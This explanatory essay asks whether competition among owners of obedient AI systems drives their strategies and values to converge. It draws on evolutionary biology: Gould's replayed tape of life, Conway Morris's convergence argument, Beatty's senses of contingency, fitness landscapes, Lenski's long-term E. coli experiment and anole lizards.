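# Do competitors converge on one growth-maximizing strategy, or does history keep them apart?

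## The question and the debate over replaying evolution

Companies, states and private people can now hand much of their work to AI systems, and they want different things from it. When these owners compete for the same resources over a long period, competition may push all of them toward the strategy that makes resources grow fastest, erasing their differences, or their starting points and later accidents may keep them different permanently. Evolutionary biologists have argued since 1989 about a closely related question, whether the living world would turn out the same if its history ran again. Economists debate a similar question, whether markets remove firms that fail to maximize profit. Much of the vocabulary for discussing the owners comes from the biologists.

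### Three owners with obedient AI

Three hypothetical owners each hold a third of all wealth. Their AI systems are intent-aligned, meaning that each tries to do what its owner wants. The first owner wants only to grow. The second wants to use its systems' earnings to pay for welfare, such as hospitals and pensions. The third also wants to grow but refuses some lines of business, such as weapons and gambling. Perfect obedience is an idealization, useful because it rules out the possibility that the owners end up alike only because their systems failed to follow their wishes. It doesn't determine what an owner wants, so the growth owner's system and the welfare owner's system can be equally capable and obedient and still use a year's income in opposite ways.

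Some invented figures show how competition could affect these three owners even if none of them changes strategy. Suppose they start with equal wealth, which grows by 10 percent a year when fully reinvested. Welfare spending lowers that growth by 3 points, and refusing business lowers it by 1 point. After 50 years, the growth owner holds 53 percent of all wealth, the refusing owner 34 percent and the welfare owner 13 percent. After 200 years, the shares are 86 percent, 14 percent and a third of one percent, even though the welfare owner is by then some 750,000 times richer than at the start.

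The arithmetic depends on the strong assumption that the three growth rates stay fixed for two centuries. The refusing owner may find a permitted business that pays just as well, and the welfare owner may decide to save for a century and spend afterwards. Either response would bring the owners' growth rates together, but the first would leave their businesses different and the second would leave their aims different. Anyone claiming that competition makes owners alike therefore needs to specify whether they mean alike in performance, strategies or values. Performance converges when owners get similar results, here similar growth rates. Strategies converge when owners follow the same rule for using resources. Values converge only when owners come to want the same things for their own sake.

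Biologists also have to distinguish between similar results and similar methods. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) use the aye-aye (a lemur) and the woodpecker to show how ancestry affects the way species pursue a shared way of life. Both live by digging grubs out of dead wood, but the aye-aye uses its fingers and the woodpecker its beak. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* points out that even traits that look the same may have different genes behind them. An observer who compares results will therefore report more convergence than one who compares methods.

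A population of owners can also become uniform by different routes, and which values remain depends on the route. In the 200-year example, the population drifts towards uniformity by elimination. The slower growers shrink and their values lose influence, while the survivor stays as it was at the start. If the welfare owner instead copies the growth owner's investment plan, the strategy spreads and the wish to build hospitals can survive intact. Or all three owners may work out separately that more wealth now serves nearly any purpose later, and so choose growth as a means. Somebody who looked at three identical, fast-growing portfolios could not tell which of these had happened until the welfare owner began to spend.

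### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's reply

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known argument that the outcome of evolution depends on history in *Wonderful Life* (1989), a book about the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed from the Cambrian period, when many kinds of animal first appear in the record. He asked readers to imagine rewinding the tape of life to some point in the past, erasing everything since, and letting it run again. He expected every rerun to produce a living world quite unlike ours.

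The case rests on the Burgess animals. They had many different body plans, but only a few lasted. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, John Beatty (2006) describes two ways to read this. If the survivors were much better adapted than the rest, the same animals would survive every replay. If the forms were equally well adapted in different ways, survival was more like a lottery, and a replay would favour others. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* recounts that Gould held the second view because no Cambrian body plan was obviously superior to the others. One survivor was *Pikaia*, the first known chordate and perhaps an ancestor of all vertebrates. If it had died out, there might be no fish, birds or people. The surviving body plans have changed little since, so the early extinctions had lasting effects.

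Simon Conway Morris, a Cambridge palaeontologist, did the detailed work on the fossils that Gould's book relied on, but drew the opposite conclusion from them. Conway Morris (2003), in *Life's Solution*, bases his argument on convergence, the independent evolution of similar structures in separate lineages. Eyes, ears, legs and wings all evolved more than once. A review of *Life's Solution* in Palaeontologia Electronica gives the example of the sabre-toothed cats of North America and similar marsupials in South America, which evolved sabre teeth independently. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, adds Triassic reptiles so like dinosaurs that palaeontologists had classed some of them as dinosaurs. Such matches should be rare if Gould was right about evolution's sensitivity to history, but Conway Morris thinks they are everywhere, from molecules to social systems.

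Conway Morris argues that evolution converges even though the space of possible organisms is enormous. Temple Smith and Harold Morowitz estimated how many proteins are possible. Proteins use twenty kinds of amino acid, so a chain of 100 can take 20<sup>100</sup> forms, or about 10<sup>130</sup>. If one in a million of these dissolves in water, and one in a million of the soluble ones is chemically active, about 10<sup>118</sup> candidates remain, far more than there are stars in the universe. Smith and Morowitz took this as a reason to think evolution inherently unpredictable. Conway Morris answers that nearly all of the space is useless and that the workable designs sit on "islands of stability", which lineages reach repeatedly from different directions. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes* similarly argues that a limited set of niches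 poses a limited set of problems, which have a finite number of solutions.

Conway Morris then argues that all the main properties that characterize humans are convergent, so given time something like us was bound to appear. This step is shakier than his catalogue of convergences, because showing that each property evolved several times does not establish that all of them would come together in one animal. Rolston (2005), in *Inevitable Humans*, notes that some turning points look like single events, above all the merger in which one microbe took in another that became the mitochondrion, which supplies complex cells with energy. Others put old parts to new uses. For example, the proteins in the lens of the eye began as heat-shock proteins that happened to be transparent. Rolston argues that such events open up possibilities that did not exist before, and that calling the results inherent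 from the start explains little.

The two palaeontologists are partly discussing different things, Gould our particular species and Conway Morris a general type. But they also disagree about the general type. Conway Morris expects it to return, while Gould, in a passage Bayesian Spectacles quotes in *Replaying the Tape of Life*, gives only a vanishingly small chance that "anything like human intelligence would grace the replay".

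If Conway Morris's view holds for owners, all three should end up with much the same strategy wherever they start. Under Gould's view, luck would help decide which owners survive an early shake-out, and the survivors would then shape everything that follows.

### Two meanings of contingency

Gould never formally defined contingency, and he described the replay in two inconsistent ways. In some passages the tape restarts from an identical point, while in others a small early event is changed first. Beatty's 2006 paper sorts the resulting confusion into two claims.

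Historical contingency can mean unpredictability, where the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, or causal dependence, where different starting points lead to different outcomes. Beatty illustrates the opposite of causal dependence with a marble at the bottom of a bowl. The marble could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, and its position doesn't show where it started. Whales, however, retain evidence of their ancestry. Like fish, they have no legs, which suits an animal that swims, but they still have rudimentary pelvises because they descend from four-legged ancestors. Both kinds of contingency can be present at once, in which case earlier events are necessary for the outcome but not sufficient.

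The two claims need different tests when applied to owners. To test for unpredictability, one would start three owners with identical wealth, AI and values, run the competition many times, and see whether lucky investments or untimely wars led to different outcomes. A test of causal dependence would start the owners with different values and check whether the difference lasted. The question about competing values is mainly about causal dependence, though luck can interfere with the answer. In the blog post *Replaying Life's Tape - No Miracles Required*, Beatty thinks the identical start was central for Gould, because a replay that begins from an altered event cannot show how the alteration came about. In the case of *Pikaia*, assuming its death at the outset would leave out the question of whether its survival was luck.

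The philosopher Eric Desjardins has tried to put both claims into one scheme. In *Historicity and explanation*, Ereshefsky and Turner (2019) summarize it as saying that history matters to an outcome under three conditions: several past states were possible, several outcomes were possible, and the probability of the outcome changes with what happened earlier. In their example, a process has a probability of 0.5 of taking one branch, and then 0.5 of taking a second that leads to the outcome, so the outcome has a probability of 0.25. If the first probability is lowered to 0.2, the outcome's probability falls to 0.1. Under this scheme, an outcome can be close to certain given the past and still depend on that past, so predictability alone does not refute contingency. In the 200-year example, the growth owner's dominance is perfectly predictable, but it depends entirely on a growth owner having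 been there at the start.

Desjardins separates simple dependence on initial conditions from path dependence. In *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency*, Ereshefsky (2014) illustrates the first with a man exposed to radiation at Chernobyl, whose chance of dying from it depends largely on the dose. In a path-dependent process, later events and their order also matter. Desjardins adds, in the PhilPeople abstract for a paper on ecological restoration, that the system has several local equilibria, and that the order and timing of events influence which one it reaches. Order can matter in finance too, as when two owners both borrow heavily and go through a market crash. The one who borrows before the crash may go bankrupt, while the one who borrows after it can buy assets cheaply.

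Ereshefsky and Turner think the scheme counts too many explanations as historical, since almost any explanation that cites a starting condition would qualify. They would reserve the label for explanations that trace a path. They also disagree with Beatty about chance, and think we can say that history matters without settling whether the universe is deterministic. McConwell and Currie argue in *Gouldian arguments and the sources of contingency* that an argument like Gould's has to name the process that produces the contingency, because the bare fact that things could have gone otherwise is not enough to support it. An argument about owners has to do the same. Luck in the market, a founder's convictions and a head start in computing power could each keep owners apart, and there is no reason to expect the three to last equally long.

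### One peak or several

Evolution combines chance with natural selection. Mutation produces new genetic variants at random, and recombination reshuffles existing ones. Natural selection favours variants whose carriers survive and reproduce better in their environment. Blount and colleagues call selection deterministic because it acts systematically, so the same advantage in the same conditions tends to bring the same result. Genetic drift is the change in how common variants are that occurs because chance affects which individuals leave offspring. A helpful mutation can vanish through drift while it is still rare, and in a small population a harmful one can spread to every member.

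How far selection can override chance depends on how fitness varies from one type to the next. Biologists picture this variation as a landscape in which each point is a possible type, neighbouring points are one mutation apart, and height represents fitness. Selection tends to move a population uphill. Discover's *The arc of evolutionary genetics may be irreversible* traces two versions of this landscape to founders of population genetics, a smooth one with a single symmetrical peak to Ronald Fisher and a rugged one to Sewall Wright.

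An example with two mutations, A and B, shows why this matters. Suppose the original type has a fitness of 1.0, A alone 1.1, B alone 1.05 and the pair 1.2. Each mutation raises fitness whichever comes first, so the population ends with both, and the outcome doesn't reveal the order. Now suppose each mutation alone lowers fitness to 0.9, while the pair stays at 1.2. The map then has two peaks, the original type and the pair, with a valley between them. A population that starts as the original type stays there, even though the pair is fitter, because either mutation alone would lower its fitness. A population that starts with both mutations keeps both. One that starts in the valley, with A alone, can reach either peak, depending on whether it gains B or loses A first. Both of Beatty's meanings apply here, because the outcome depends on the starting point for populations on the peaks and is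 unpredictable for the one in the valley.

Real landscapes have far more dimensions than a drawing can show, and Blount and colleagues warn that a change in the environment can move the peaks or turn a hill into a valley. Rugged landscapes also do not always trap a population. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) reviews laboratory work in which rugged landscapes turned out to be broadly accessible. We therefore need to know whether uphill routes lead to the high peaks, as well as how many peaks there are.

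For owners, each point on the map is a strategy, and its height is the growth rate it yields. If there is a single peak and all three owners keep climbing, their strategies converge wherever they began. But the refusing owner rules out part of the map, and if the highest peak is there, this owner cannot reach the same point as the growth owner. Welfare spending doesn't rule out any strategies, so the welfare owner can reach the same peak as the growth owner and run the same businesses equally well, while growing more slowly because part of the yield goes to hospitals.

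### Where owners differ from lineages

Blount and colleagues remark that natural selection has "no clear analog in human history". Economists who treat profit as a kind of fitness would disagree, but the remark is a fair warning against taking the comparison too far. The most obvious difference is that bacteria have no values, so we can't ask whether a lineage's aims survived while its methods changed. Results from biology can help us judge whether owners' performance and strategies converge, but they offer almost no evidence about whether owners' values survive.

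A laboratory flask holds millions of bacteria, whereas the contest between AI owners may also come down to only a handful of companies and states. With so few competitors, luck does not average out, and one lost war or bad bet could remove an owner long before a one-point difference in growth mattered. That favours contingency, and owners' long lives may too. In the best-known evolution experiment, which follows twelve populations that began identical, the bacteria pass through about 500 generations every 75 days. A state or a company can last for centuries, and selection on it has to work through slow shifts in wealth, with far fewer rounds of trial and error. On the other hand, a long-lived owner can deliberately change strategy many times, which a bacterium cannot do.

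Foresight more clearly favours convergence. Natural selection "has no forethought", as American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* (2017) puts it, and responds only to the fitness of variants that already exist. Owners can see, or believe they see, a strategy that would eventually bring faster growth, and accept ten years of losses to reach it. Capable AI should improve such planning, and if it gives every owner the same good advice, it also removes differences that came only from ignorance. The forecast can be wrong, in which case the owners may all converge on the same inferior strategy.

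Copying may be the largest difference between biological evolution and competition among companies. Genes pass mainly from parent to offspring, although microbes exchange some between lineages, so a woodpecker cannot copy the long finger an aye-aye uses to pull grubs from wood. A company can copy a rival's strategy within months by studying the rival's product, hiring its staff or buying the same AI system, and it need not change its own reasons for wanting money.

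## Twelve bacterial populations that began identical

Beatty's test for unpredictability requires several runs from the same starting point under the same conditions. Nobody can do this with companies or states, but the microbiologist Richard Lenski did it with bacteria. In 1988 he started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, from a single strain and let them evolve in separate flasks. The experiment is still running. The populations have stayed close in performance, though they carry different mutations and one has evolved the ability to eat something the others cannot.

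### Daily transfers and frozen ancestors

Lenski began as a field ecologist but grew tired of trapping beetles in the woods, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025). Bacteria let him watch thousands of generations. In *What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017), Lenski lists the questions behind the experiment, including how long fitness can keep rising and whether replicate populations adapt to identical environments in the same way.

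Every day a researcher moves 0.1 millilitres of each culture into 9.9 millilitres of fresh medium, a dilution of 1 to 100, and returns the flasks to a shaking incubator at 37°C. The bacteria multiply until they run out of glucose, the sugar that limits their growth, and then stop growing until the next transfer. Regrowing 100-fold takes about 6.6 doublings, so a day is about 6.6 generations and a year about 2,400. The bacteria cannot exchange genes, so new mutations are the only source of variation, and any change the populations share must have arisen separately in each.

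Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples at −80°C. The cells survive, so researchers can later thaw an ancestor and compete it against its own descendants, or restart a population from an earlier point in its history.

To measure fitness, the researchers grow two types in one flask and compare how fast they multiply. They can tell the types apart by color because six of the populations descend from a variant with a single mutation that turns colonies white instead of red on a test plate but doesn't affect growth in the flasks. They mix a red competitor with a white one in equal volumes, spread a sample on a plate and count the colonies. After one or more daily cycles of growth, they count again and calculate how much each type multiplied. Relative fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates. Suppose the ancestor multiplies 21-fold in a day and the evolved type 179-fold. The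 natural logarithms of these numbers are 3.04 and 5.19, so the evolved type has a relative fitness of 5.19/3.04, or 1.7. Its share of the mixture grows from half to nine tenths in that day.

The bacteria spent three years in Jeffrey Barrick's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin before returning to Michigan State. The count resumed there at 82,000 generations on September 10, 2025 (The Long-Term Evolution Experiment, *Return of the coli*, 2025). According to Barrick (2025) in *LTEE Updates*, DNA sequencing in 2023 showed that somebody had swapped two of the flasks and that a foreign bacterium had got into a third. Because of such contamination, one population was 2,500 generations behind most of the others when the experiment reached 80,000.

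### Fitness after 60,000 generations

Early progress was fast, and then it slowed. The slowdown could mean that the populations were approaching a maximum, or only that improvements were getting harder to find. Michael Wiser and colleagues had fitted a curve for each possibility to the first 50,000 generations. In both, *w* is average fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* is the number of generations. The bounded curve is

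w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

Here the fraction t / (t + 4431) creeps towards 1, so fitness can never exceed 1.7007. Half of the possible gain arrives by generation 4,431. The alternative is a power law,

w = (0.00515t + 1)<sup>0.0950</sup>

which also flattens but has no ceiling. Once *t* is large, each doubling of the time elapsed raises fitness by about 7 percent.

| Generation | Bounded curve | Power law |
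|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1.6308 | 1.6597 |
| 50,000 | 1.6437 | 1.6951 |
| 60,000 | 1.6525 | 1.7246 |
| Gain from 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% |

The two curves differ so little at this stage that telling them apart took many measurements. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran 1,134 competitions on nine of the populations, about 40 for each population at each of the three generations in the table. They left out three populations that no longer formed countable colonies or that had changed their diet. Each population competed against a bacterium from generation 40,000, because the original ancestor would have lost too quickly for small differences to show.

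Average fitness rose in all nine populations over both intervals. The total gain was 5.1 percent, almost four times what the bounded curve predicts and somewhat more than the power law predicts. Only the last 10,000 generations strictly test the forecasts, because the curves had been fitted to data that included the earlier ones. Fitness rose 2.7 percent over those last generations, compared with predictions of 0.5 percent from the bounded curve and 1.7 percent from the power law. The bounded curve clearly fails this test, while the power law remains plausible, though 60,000 generations are too few to rule out a much higher limit on fitness. The power law's predictions are not absurd even when extended for millions of generations, because some bacteria already grow at the predicted rates in ideal conditions.

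No comparable measurements exist yet for the latest samples. At 82,500 generations, the power law predicts a fitness of 1.78 and the bounded curve predicts 1.66. When the populations reached 80,000 generations in August 2024, Barrick's list of questions for further research included which population competes best for glucose.

If there is one best way to live on glucose in a flask, the bacteria had not reached it after 60,000 generations in a constant environment. Their fitness is similar because it rose at similar rates. Owners who looked alike after a few decades of competition might likewise be about equally successful with different strategies, and we could then infer little from their similarity about where they would end up.

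### Similar fitness, different mutations

The nine populations are close in fitness but not equal. After removing measurement error, Lenski and colleagues put the standard deviation among them at about 5 percent. Much of this spread comes from four unusual populations. Three had become hypermutators, with mutation rates roughly 100 times the original, and were the fittest at every time point. Without them, the standard deviation falls to between 2.5 and 4 percent. Excluding Ara+1, the other unusual population, leaves five whose estimated standard deviation falls from 1.85 percent at 40,000 generations to 1.35 percent at 60,000, but five populations are too few to establish a trend.

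A gap of 1 or 2 percent is harmless while each population has its own flask, but it would matter a great deal in a shared one. If two populations were mixed in equal parts and one had a steady advantage of 1.5 percent, that one would make up 99 percent of the mixture in a little over two months. Owners share a market, so a difference in growth too small to notice in a side-by-side comparison could still eliminate one of them.

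Ara+1 was at least 4 percent less fit than every other population at all three time points. It also gained the least, 2.5 percent in 20,000 generations, even though it had the most room for improvement. Lenski and colleagues conclude that it is stuck in a region of the fitness landscape where few beneficial mutations are available. They conjecture that the cause is a piece of mobile DNA that was unusually active in this population. When such a piece jumps into a gene, it tends to disable it, which can be useful at the time but leaves little for later mutations to fine-tune.

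Ara+1 stands out because diminishing returns normally bring the populations closer in fitness. In the flasks, a helpful mutation usually helps less in a bacterium that is already fit. This is a form of epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are already present. If one population has a fitness of 1.30 and another 1.50, and the next mutation adds 6 percent to the first and 2 percent to the second, they move to 1.38 and 1.53, and the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.15. This can happen whichever mutations the two populations carry. A model that combines diminishing returns with competition between helpful mutations in the same flask produces the power law.

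All twelve populations evolved larger cells and faster growth, and all twelve acquired mutations in *nadR*, a gene that limits the production of a molecule used throughout metabolism. In populations with normal mutation rates, Lenski reports, more than half of the mutations that change a protein fall in just 2 percent of the protein-coding genes. Chance alone would not produce that concentration; selection repeatedly favors changes to the same genes. Yet two populations hardly ever have exactly the same mutation, and Blount and colleagues add that populations with similar fitness on glucose can differ considerably on other foods. Similarly, business owners who had become equally good at one kind of business could turn out to be unequal if the business changed.

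Diminishing returns is a form of epistasis that tends to erase the effects of history, but other forms preserve them. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that if mutations acted independently, later ones would not depend on earlier ones, and there would be no meaningful contingency. Contingency arises when a mutation is beneficial only in bacteria that already have certain other mutations.

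Woods and colleagues, whose work Blount and colleagues describe, took four early bacteria from frozen samples of one population. Two lineages had competed in that population, and the one that was fitter early on eventually died out. When the researchers reran the contest, the less fit lineage tended to win because it was more likely to produce highly beneficial mutations later. An interaction between mutations in two genes accounted for the difference. Selection responds only to present fitness, so the less fit lineage could win only because it survived long enough to acquire those later mutations.

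Mutations can also spread without helping at all. In 2024, according to her account in Barrick's updates, the laboratory manager Alexa Morton noticed red colonies in a population that should have produced only white ones. About one colony in a hundred was red at 80,000 generations, about half were at 80,500, and all were at 80,767. Sequencing found an exact reversal of the mutation that had separated the two founding strains. Since the reversal makes no difference in the flasks, it must have spread by being in the same cells as some useful mutation, which nobody had yet identified. A trait shared by all the survivors of a competition need not be the reason they survived, and the same is true of a successful owner's values.

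### The population that began to eat citrate

Besides glucose, the medium contains a large amount of citrate. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, trace the high level to a 1950 recipe, in which extra citrate made penicillin deadlier and so helped researchers isolate certain mutants. Later laboratories kept the recipe although they rarely needed the citrate. A small dose helps *E. coli* take up iron, but the medium has about 170 times that dose, and about twelve molecules of citrate for every molecule of glucose.

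*E. coli* cannot normally eat citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists use this inability to help define the species. For fifteen years none of the twelve populations ate it. Then in 2003, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began to eat it. They became dominant between generations 31,500 and 33,000, the population grew several times larger, and the flask became visibly cloudier. According to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, bacteria that could not eat citrate survived alongside them for some 10,000 generations before dying out. At 80,000 generations the other eleven populations still could not eat citrate.

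Such a rare event might have required one extremely improbable mutation, which could have occurred in any flask at any time. Or the mutation might have worked only in bacteria that had already acquired certain others. Rerunning evolution from frozen ancestors could distinguish the two explanations. Early and late ancestors should be equally likely to produce citrate eaters if a single lucky mutation was responsible, but late ancestors should be more likely to produce them if the population's history mattered.

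Blount and colleagues revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and replayed their evolution thousands of times. Citrate eaters appeared again only in replays that began with bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. They were rare even then, so the experiment could not show exactly which earlier mutations mattered. But it is strong evidence against the ability having been equally likely to evolve at every point in the population's history.

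Later work explained the mechanism. *E. coli* already has a gene, *citT*, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is off when oxygen is present. In the successful lineage, a DNA duplication placed a copy of *citT* next to a switch that works with oxygen. The cell could now take in citrate, though poorly, because the protein has to export another useful molecule, such as succinate, in exchange. A second mutation turned on a pump that retrieves the exported molecules. With both changes, the bacteria could use all the citrate in the flask.

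To find out why this took so long, Leon and colleagues inserted the active *citT* gene into bacteria from different times in the population's history and tested each altered strain against a matching strain without it. In the earliest bacteria, the gene raised fitness by an estimated 1.7 percent. In the main lineage between about 10,000 and 20,000 generations, it lowered fitness by 5.4 percent. By 25,000 generations it had almost no effect, and by 29,000 it raised fitness by 2.4 percent. In some side branches, it lowered fitness by more than 20 percent.

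The first step toward eating citrate was already useful at the outset, but Leon and colleagues explain that it faced too much competition then. Mutations that improved growth on glucose were common and brought much larger benefits, so their carriers would have displaced any weak citrate eater before it could acquire the second mutation. Some of the mutations that spread then made the first step harmful. Its 2.4 percent benefit could survive long enough for the second mutation to follow only after further mutations had removed the harm and the easy gains on glucose had dwindled. The diminishing returns that keep the populations close together in fitness therefore also helped one of them evolve to eat citrate.

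Other laboratories have obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* in eight weeks or less by leaving starving bacteria with only citrate to eat. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question how much the long wait in Lenski's flasks shows about contingency. The quick results show that the species can evolve the ability easily, but they don't refute the replays. Under starvation, a cell without the mutation cannot reproduce at all, so the first step helps a cell whatever other mutations it has. Leon and colleagues argue that such conditions hide the effects of history that appear when glucose is added every day. Both results can be right, and together they suggest that contingency depends partly on how good the alternatives are. Similarly, a company with a profitable main business may pass over a new one for decades, even though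 it would try it at once if it were about to fail.

The citrate eaters matter more than a single exception among twelve populations would suggest, because they gained access to a food supply larger than the one all twelve had relied on. If the populations had competed with one another, the number that followed the usual path would have been a poor guide to where most of the resources ended up.

### Relative fitness and growth

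A 70 percent gain in fitness does not mean 70 percent faster growth. *The stagnation paradox* (Kokko, 2021) found this misreading in the experiment's Wikipedia article, whose own source reports that evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows separately. The evolved cells are larger, and they start growing sooner after a transfer than the ancestor, which takes about an hour. An early start helps more when a rival is eating the same glucose than when a population has it all to itself.

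Kokko gives three invented cases in which one type gains the same ground on another. Each begins with a million individuals of both types. In the first, the old type grows to 2 million and the new type to 3.4 million. In the second, the old type stays at 1 million while the new type grows to 1.7 million. In the third, there is room for only 2 million altogether, so the old type falls to 740,740 and the new one rises to 1,259,260. The new type's share goes from 50 to 63 percent every time, although the total population grows by 170 percent in the first case and not at all in the third. (Kokko measures the 70 percent advantage by how many times each type multiplies, whereas Lenski's figure compares growth rates, so the two are not interchangeable.)

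If the third contest continues, the old type disappears. Each individual of the new type then merely replaces itself, as the old type did before the new one arrived. Kokko uses a decomposition to show where the improvement went. Write W for the average fitness of the old type and W′ for that of the new, and let E be an environment full of the old type and E′ one full of the new. The total change is

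(W′ in E′) − (W in E) = [(W′ in E) − (W in E)] + [(W′ in E′) − (W′ in E)]

The first bracket is the new type's advantage while it is still rare, which in the example is 1.7 − 1 = 0.7. The second is what the new type loses once its neighbours are as good as it is, 1 − 1.7 = −0.7. The sum is zero. Natural selection guarantees only that the first bracket is positive.

In the citrate experiments, the active *citT* gene delayed growth at the start of the day in the strains it harmed most. Those strains reached a higher density than their unaltered relatives when they grew alone, but lost when the two grew together because the delay let the competitor take the glucose.

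Falling yields can also distort the measurement of fitness. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) compares Lenski's measure, which counts advantage per generation of the ancestor, with one that counts it per daily cycle. In the earlier example, the ancestor multiplied 21-fold and the evolved type 179-fold. Suppose a second evolved type uses more glucose per cell, so that the food runs out sooner, after the ancestor has multiplied 15-fold and the second type 110-fold. Per generation, the second type has the higher fitness, 1.74 against 1.70. But in a day it multiplies its ratio to the ancestor by only 7.3, compared with 8.5 for the first type. The two measures rank the types differently because the second type cut short the ancestor's growth, which reduced the number of generations that Lenski's measure divides by.

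In principle, this could have produced the experiment's main result by mistake. In Fink and Manhart's simulations of bacteria whose yield keeps falling after their other traits have stopped improving, fitness per generation continues to rise while fitness per cycle levels off. But when they reanalysed the real competitions against the ancestor, the long-term trend was the same under both measures. The ranking of the populations differed between the measures at almost every time point, and so did the fittest population overall. The reanalysis does not cover the 2015 competitions, in which the opponents were much more evenly matched, but it is a reason to trust the shared upward trend more than any ranking of the populations.

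For owners, "growth-maximizing" has the same ambiguity. It could mean the strategy that would make an owner richest without rivals, the one that adds most to everyone's combined wealth, or the one that gains the largest share against its actual rivals. Selection in a shared flask favors gains in share, and so would competition between owners if the larger share brought control of the resources. In the 200-year example, each owner's growth rate did not depend on the others, so all three meanings coincided. They differ once owners need the same scarce inputs. An owner who buys up computer chips mainly to keep them from rivals may grow more slowly than it could have, yet end up with a larger share of a smaller total.

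## Lineages that began with different histories

Lenski's twelve populations began identical, so every lasting difference between them arose later. The growth, welfare and refusing owners differ from the start. They more closely resemble lineages with different pasts that face the same conditions, which is Beatty's test for causal dependence. Such cases have occurred many times in nature, without controls, and biologists have studied them more carefully in laboratories. The lineages often end up about equally fit, but how they adapt usually reflects their ancestry, and some end up less fit than others.

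### Lizards, woodpeckers and a missing denominator

Anoles, a genus of about 400 lizard species, are among the best-known cases of convergence. *A high-quality genome for the slender anole (Anolis apletophallus)* recounts how communities with similar sets of body types evolved repeatedly on the large Caribbean islands. Each body type suits a different part of the habitat. *phytools 2.0*, a paper on software for studying evolutionary trees, describes two of these body types, both of which evolved more than once. "Crown-giants" are large lizards with relatively short tails and large scales on their toe pads. "Grass-bush" anoles are small, perch near the ground, and use their long tails to control the pitch of their bodies when they jump.

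The same set of body types evolved on different islands, while the species on any one island remained different from each other. According to the reconstruction in *Summarizing Evolutionary Trajectories from Phylogenetic Character Maps of Discrete Traits*, lineages that moved into a new body type mostly stayed in it. Evolution therefore repeated itself across islands, even though a single lineage would show an early change that lasted. Separate markets could likewise develop the same range of businesses without the owners in any one market becoming alike.

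The same lizards converged much less in how they signal. Male anoles advertise their territories by bobbing their heads and extending a throat fan called a dewlap, which is hard to see in dim light among windblown plants. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* (Ord 2026) compares the solutions on two islands. Jamaican anoles flick the dewlap out quickly and repeatedly, which they can do because of a change in muscle physiology in the ancestor of the western Caribbean species. Puerto Rican anoles lack that change, and instead time their displays to avoid the worst conditions and adjust the speed of their head-bobs. Researchers used robots to perform both displays to wild anoles, and the two worked equally well over long distances.

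Similarly, the aye-aye and the woodpecker dig out grubs with different parts of the body. Blount and colleagues distinguish such cases from two other ways lineages can fail to converge. Lineages may adopt different solutions altogether, as when one plant defends itself with thorns and another with poison. Or one lineage may be stuck on a lower peak, with a worse solution than its rival's. Only being stuck necessarily means worse performance, so a difference in method doesn't by itself show that either lineage is losing.

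It is hard to tell from such cases how often evolution converges. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times, but nobody knows how many other predators faced similar conditions and never evolved them. The same problem arises even with many more cases. Scossa, Bulut and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, report that C4 photosynthesis, a way of capturing carbon that helps plants save water, evolved independently at least 61 times. That would be 61 percent of the lineages that would have benefited from it if there were 100 of them, but only 0.6 percent if there were 10,000.

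Blount and colleagues also list types that evolved only once, including elephants, octopuses, chameleons and the platypus. They point to New Zealand, which had no native land mammals except bats. If similar environments reliably produced the same animals, something very like the missing mammals should have evolved there. New Zealand instead had kiwis, giant flightless moas and a bat that spends much of its time on the ground. This is a problem for Conway Morris's view, though a defender could reply that the islands' animals had too little time or too few suitable ancestors.

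Scossa and colleagues note that natural selection is only one possible cause of the similarities on the list. Constraints may leave a lineage few other options, and genetic drift can produce the same trait twice by chance. The cases also aren't always independent. *Chromosomal inversions from an initial ecotypic divergence drive a gradual repeated radiation*, a study of Galápagos beetles, points out that when similar forms evolve on several islands, selection has often acted on the same old gene variants each time. Similar forms on ten islands may therefore amount to far fewer than ten separate trials.

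### Separating adaptation, chance and history

In an experiment, researchers know how many lineages faced the problem, including those that failed to converge. Michael Travisano, Lenski and others (1995) ran the first experiment designed to measure how much a lineage's earlier history affects its later evolution. They took one bacterium from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. From each bacterium, they started three new populations, 36 in all, and let them evolve for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. The founders' fitness on maltose varied widely.

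This design separates three influences. Adaptation is the change in the average across all populations. Chance is the spread among populations with the same founder, because they began identical. History is the spread among the averages for different founders, beyond what chance would produce. The invented figures below, for three founders instead of twelve, show the calculation.

| Founder | Fitness at start | Fitness of its three populations at end | Average at end |
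|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.18, 1.20, 1.22 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.90 | 1.20, 1.22, 1.24 | 1.22 |
| C | 1.10 | 1.22, 1.24, 1.26 | 1.24 |

Average fitness rises from 0.90 to 1.22, so adaptation contributes 0.32. Chance contributes 0.02, the standard deviation among populations with the same founder. The final averages for the three founders also have a standard deviation of 0.02, but chance alone would produce 0.02/√3 ≈ 0.012, because each average covers three populations. Subtracting the variances leaves √(0.02² − 0.012²) ≈ 0.016 for history. The founders' standard deviation was 0.20 at the start, so more than nine tenths of the effect of history has disappeared.

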